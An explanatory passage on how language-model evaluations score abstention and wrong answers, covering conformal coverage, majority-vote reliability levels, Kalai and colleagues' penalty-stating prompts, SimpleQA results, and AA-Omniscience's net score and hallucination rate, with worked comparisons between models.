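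Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only to the average over all questions. In conformal papers, "coverage" means the probability that a set includes the right answer, not the fraction of questions answered. The difference matters for a system that answers only when the set contains a single answer. Suppose the sets for 50 of 100 questions contain one answer because the samples were unanimous, and 42 of those answers are right. The other 50 sets contain two answers each, and 48 of them include the right one. The sets include the right answer for 90 of the 100 questions, which meets a 90% guarantee, but the system answers only the first 50 questions and gets 84% of them right.

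Mouzouni also reduces the method to one number, the "reliability level". It is the number of labelled questions whose most common answer is right, divided by n + 1, or 80/100 in the example. GPT-4.1 gets 96.8% on TruthfulQA, and the smaller GPT-4.1 nano gets 66.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. As Mouzouni acknowledges, the reliability level is closely related to the accuracy of a majority vote, so it can't show which individual answers to trust.

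Mouzouni describes the reliability level as a lower bound on how often the vote will be right on new questions, and suggests that 50 to 100 human judgments are enough to compute it. The bound holds only on average, because the conformal guarantee applies to a target chosen in advance, while the reliability level is computed from the labelled questions themselves. If the vote's true accuracy were 80%, a level computed from 50 random questions would be above 80% about 44% of the time. A company that needs a lower bound on one particular system's accuracy should use an ordinary confidence interval instead.

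### How do benchmarks score abstention?

Most benchmarks set c to zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular ones, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and the programming test SWE-bench. Nine gave "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, and the tenth could give it partial credit. When "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer, any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers who choose models by these scores end up with models that guess, and that adding a few specialized tests for false claims won't change this while the main benchmarks still reward guessing.

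They propose stating the penalty for a mistake in the question. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and that a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. This penalty comes from solving the abstention rule for c. For t = 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3. The later paper by Kalai and colleagues calls such questions "open rubric". A model that always guesses or always declines will do badly at some thresholds, but one that can accurately estimate its chance of being right can adapt to each threshold.

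The same paper tests a sampling method on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the system returned the first, and otherwise it abstained. For all four models, this reduced both the number of wrong answers and the number of right ones. The method therefore lowers plain accuracy, which ignores the penalty c for a wrong answer. If it withholds r right answers and w wrong ones, it is still worth using when c is greater than r/w.

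SimpleQA's grader marks each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted, so users can score its results with any penalty c for a wrong answer. In the SimpleQA Verified results of Haas and colleagues, GPT-5 was right on 50.9% of all questions and wrong on 43.7%, while Claude Opus 4 was right on 19.2% and wrong on 16.3%. GPT-5 scores higher until c reaches about 1.16. Above about 1.18, both models score below zero, and a user would do better with a system that declined every question.

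Many people quote only SimpleQA accuracy, although Kalai and colleagues note that its creators did not intend this. By that measure, OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly ahead of GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answers nearly every question and gets more than three-quarters of them wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors. GPT-5-mini comes out ahead when the questions state a penalty for wrong answers.

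Open rubrics test whether a model can adjust to a stated penalty for wrong answers, but users rarely state one. A model could do well at every threshold in the test and still guess when the prompt doesn't mention a penalty.

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, builds in a penalty of c = 1. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining costs nothing. It also reports a "hallucination rate", defined as

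wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

When *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test, only three frontier models had a net score above zero. Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, with hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. The hallucination rate leaves out the questions a model gets right, so Grok 4 was wrong on about 39% of all questions and GPT-5 on about 49%.

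Models have improved a lot since then, but they still rank differently on accuracy and error rate. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version launched in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. The approximate shares below are calculated from the published figures for the first two models.

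| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max effort) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 11% |

Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but it also gives more than four times as many wrong answers. It scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the credit for a right one. At c = 5, Fable 5.1 would score −42 and Gemini 4 Carbon 36, assuming the higher penalty didn't change either model's behaviour. Argon has a 4% hallucination rate but is not among the top three by net score, so it can have answered no more than about half of the questions correctly.

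A low hallucination rate is a poor goal by itself. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest rate, 1%. A model can reach a rate that low by declining nearly every question it can't answer, however few it can answer. A more knowledgeable model can also have a higher rate without giving more wrong answers. If two models are each wrong on 5% of questions, but one is right on 90% and the other on 50%, their hallucination rates are 50% and 10%.

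The net score avoids both problems. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now lists AA-Omniscience, which uses this score, as one of nine tests in its general index of model ability. This partly addresses the complaint that penalties for errors are confined to specialized tests. However, AA-Omniscience fixes the penalty at c = 1, which still encourages a model to answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. That threshold is too low for a user who needs nine answers in ten to be right.
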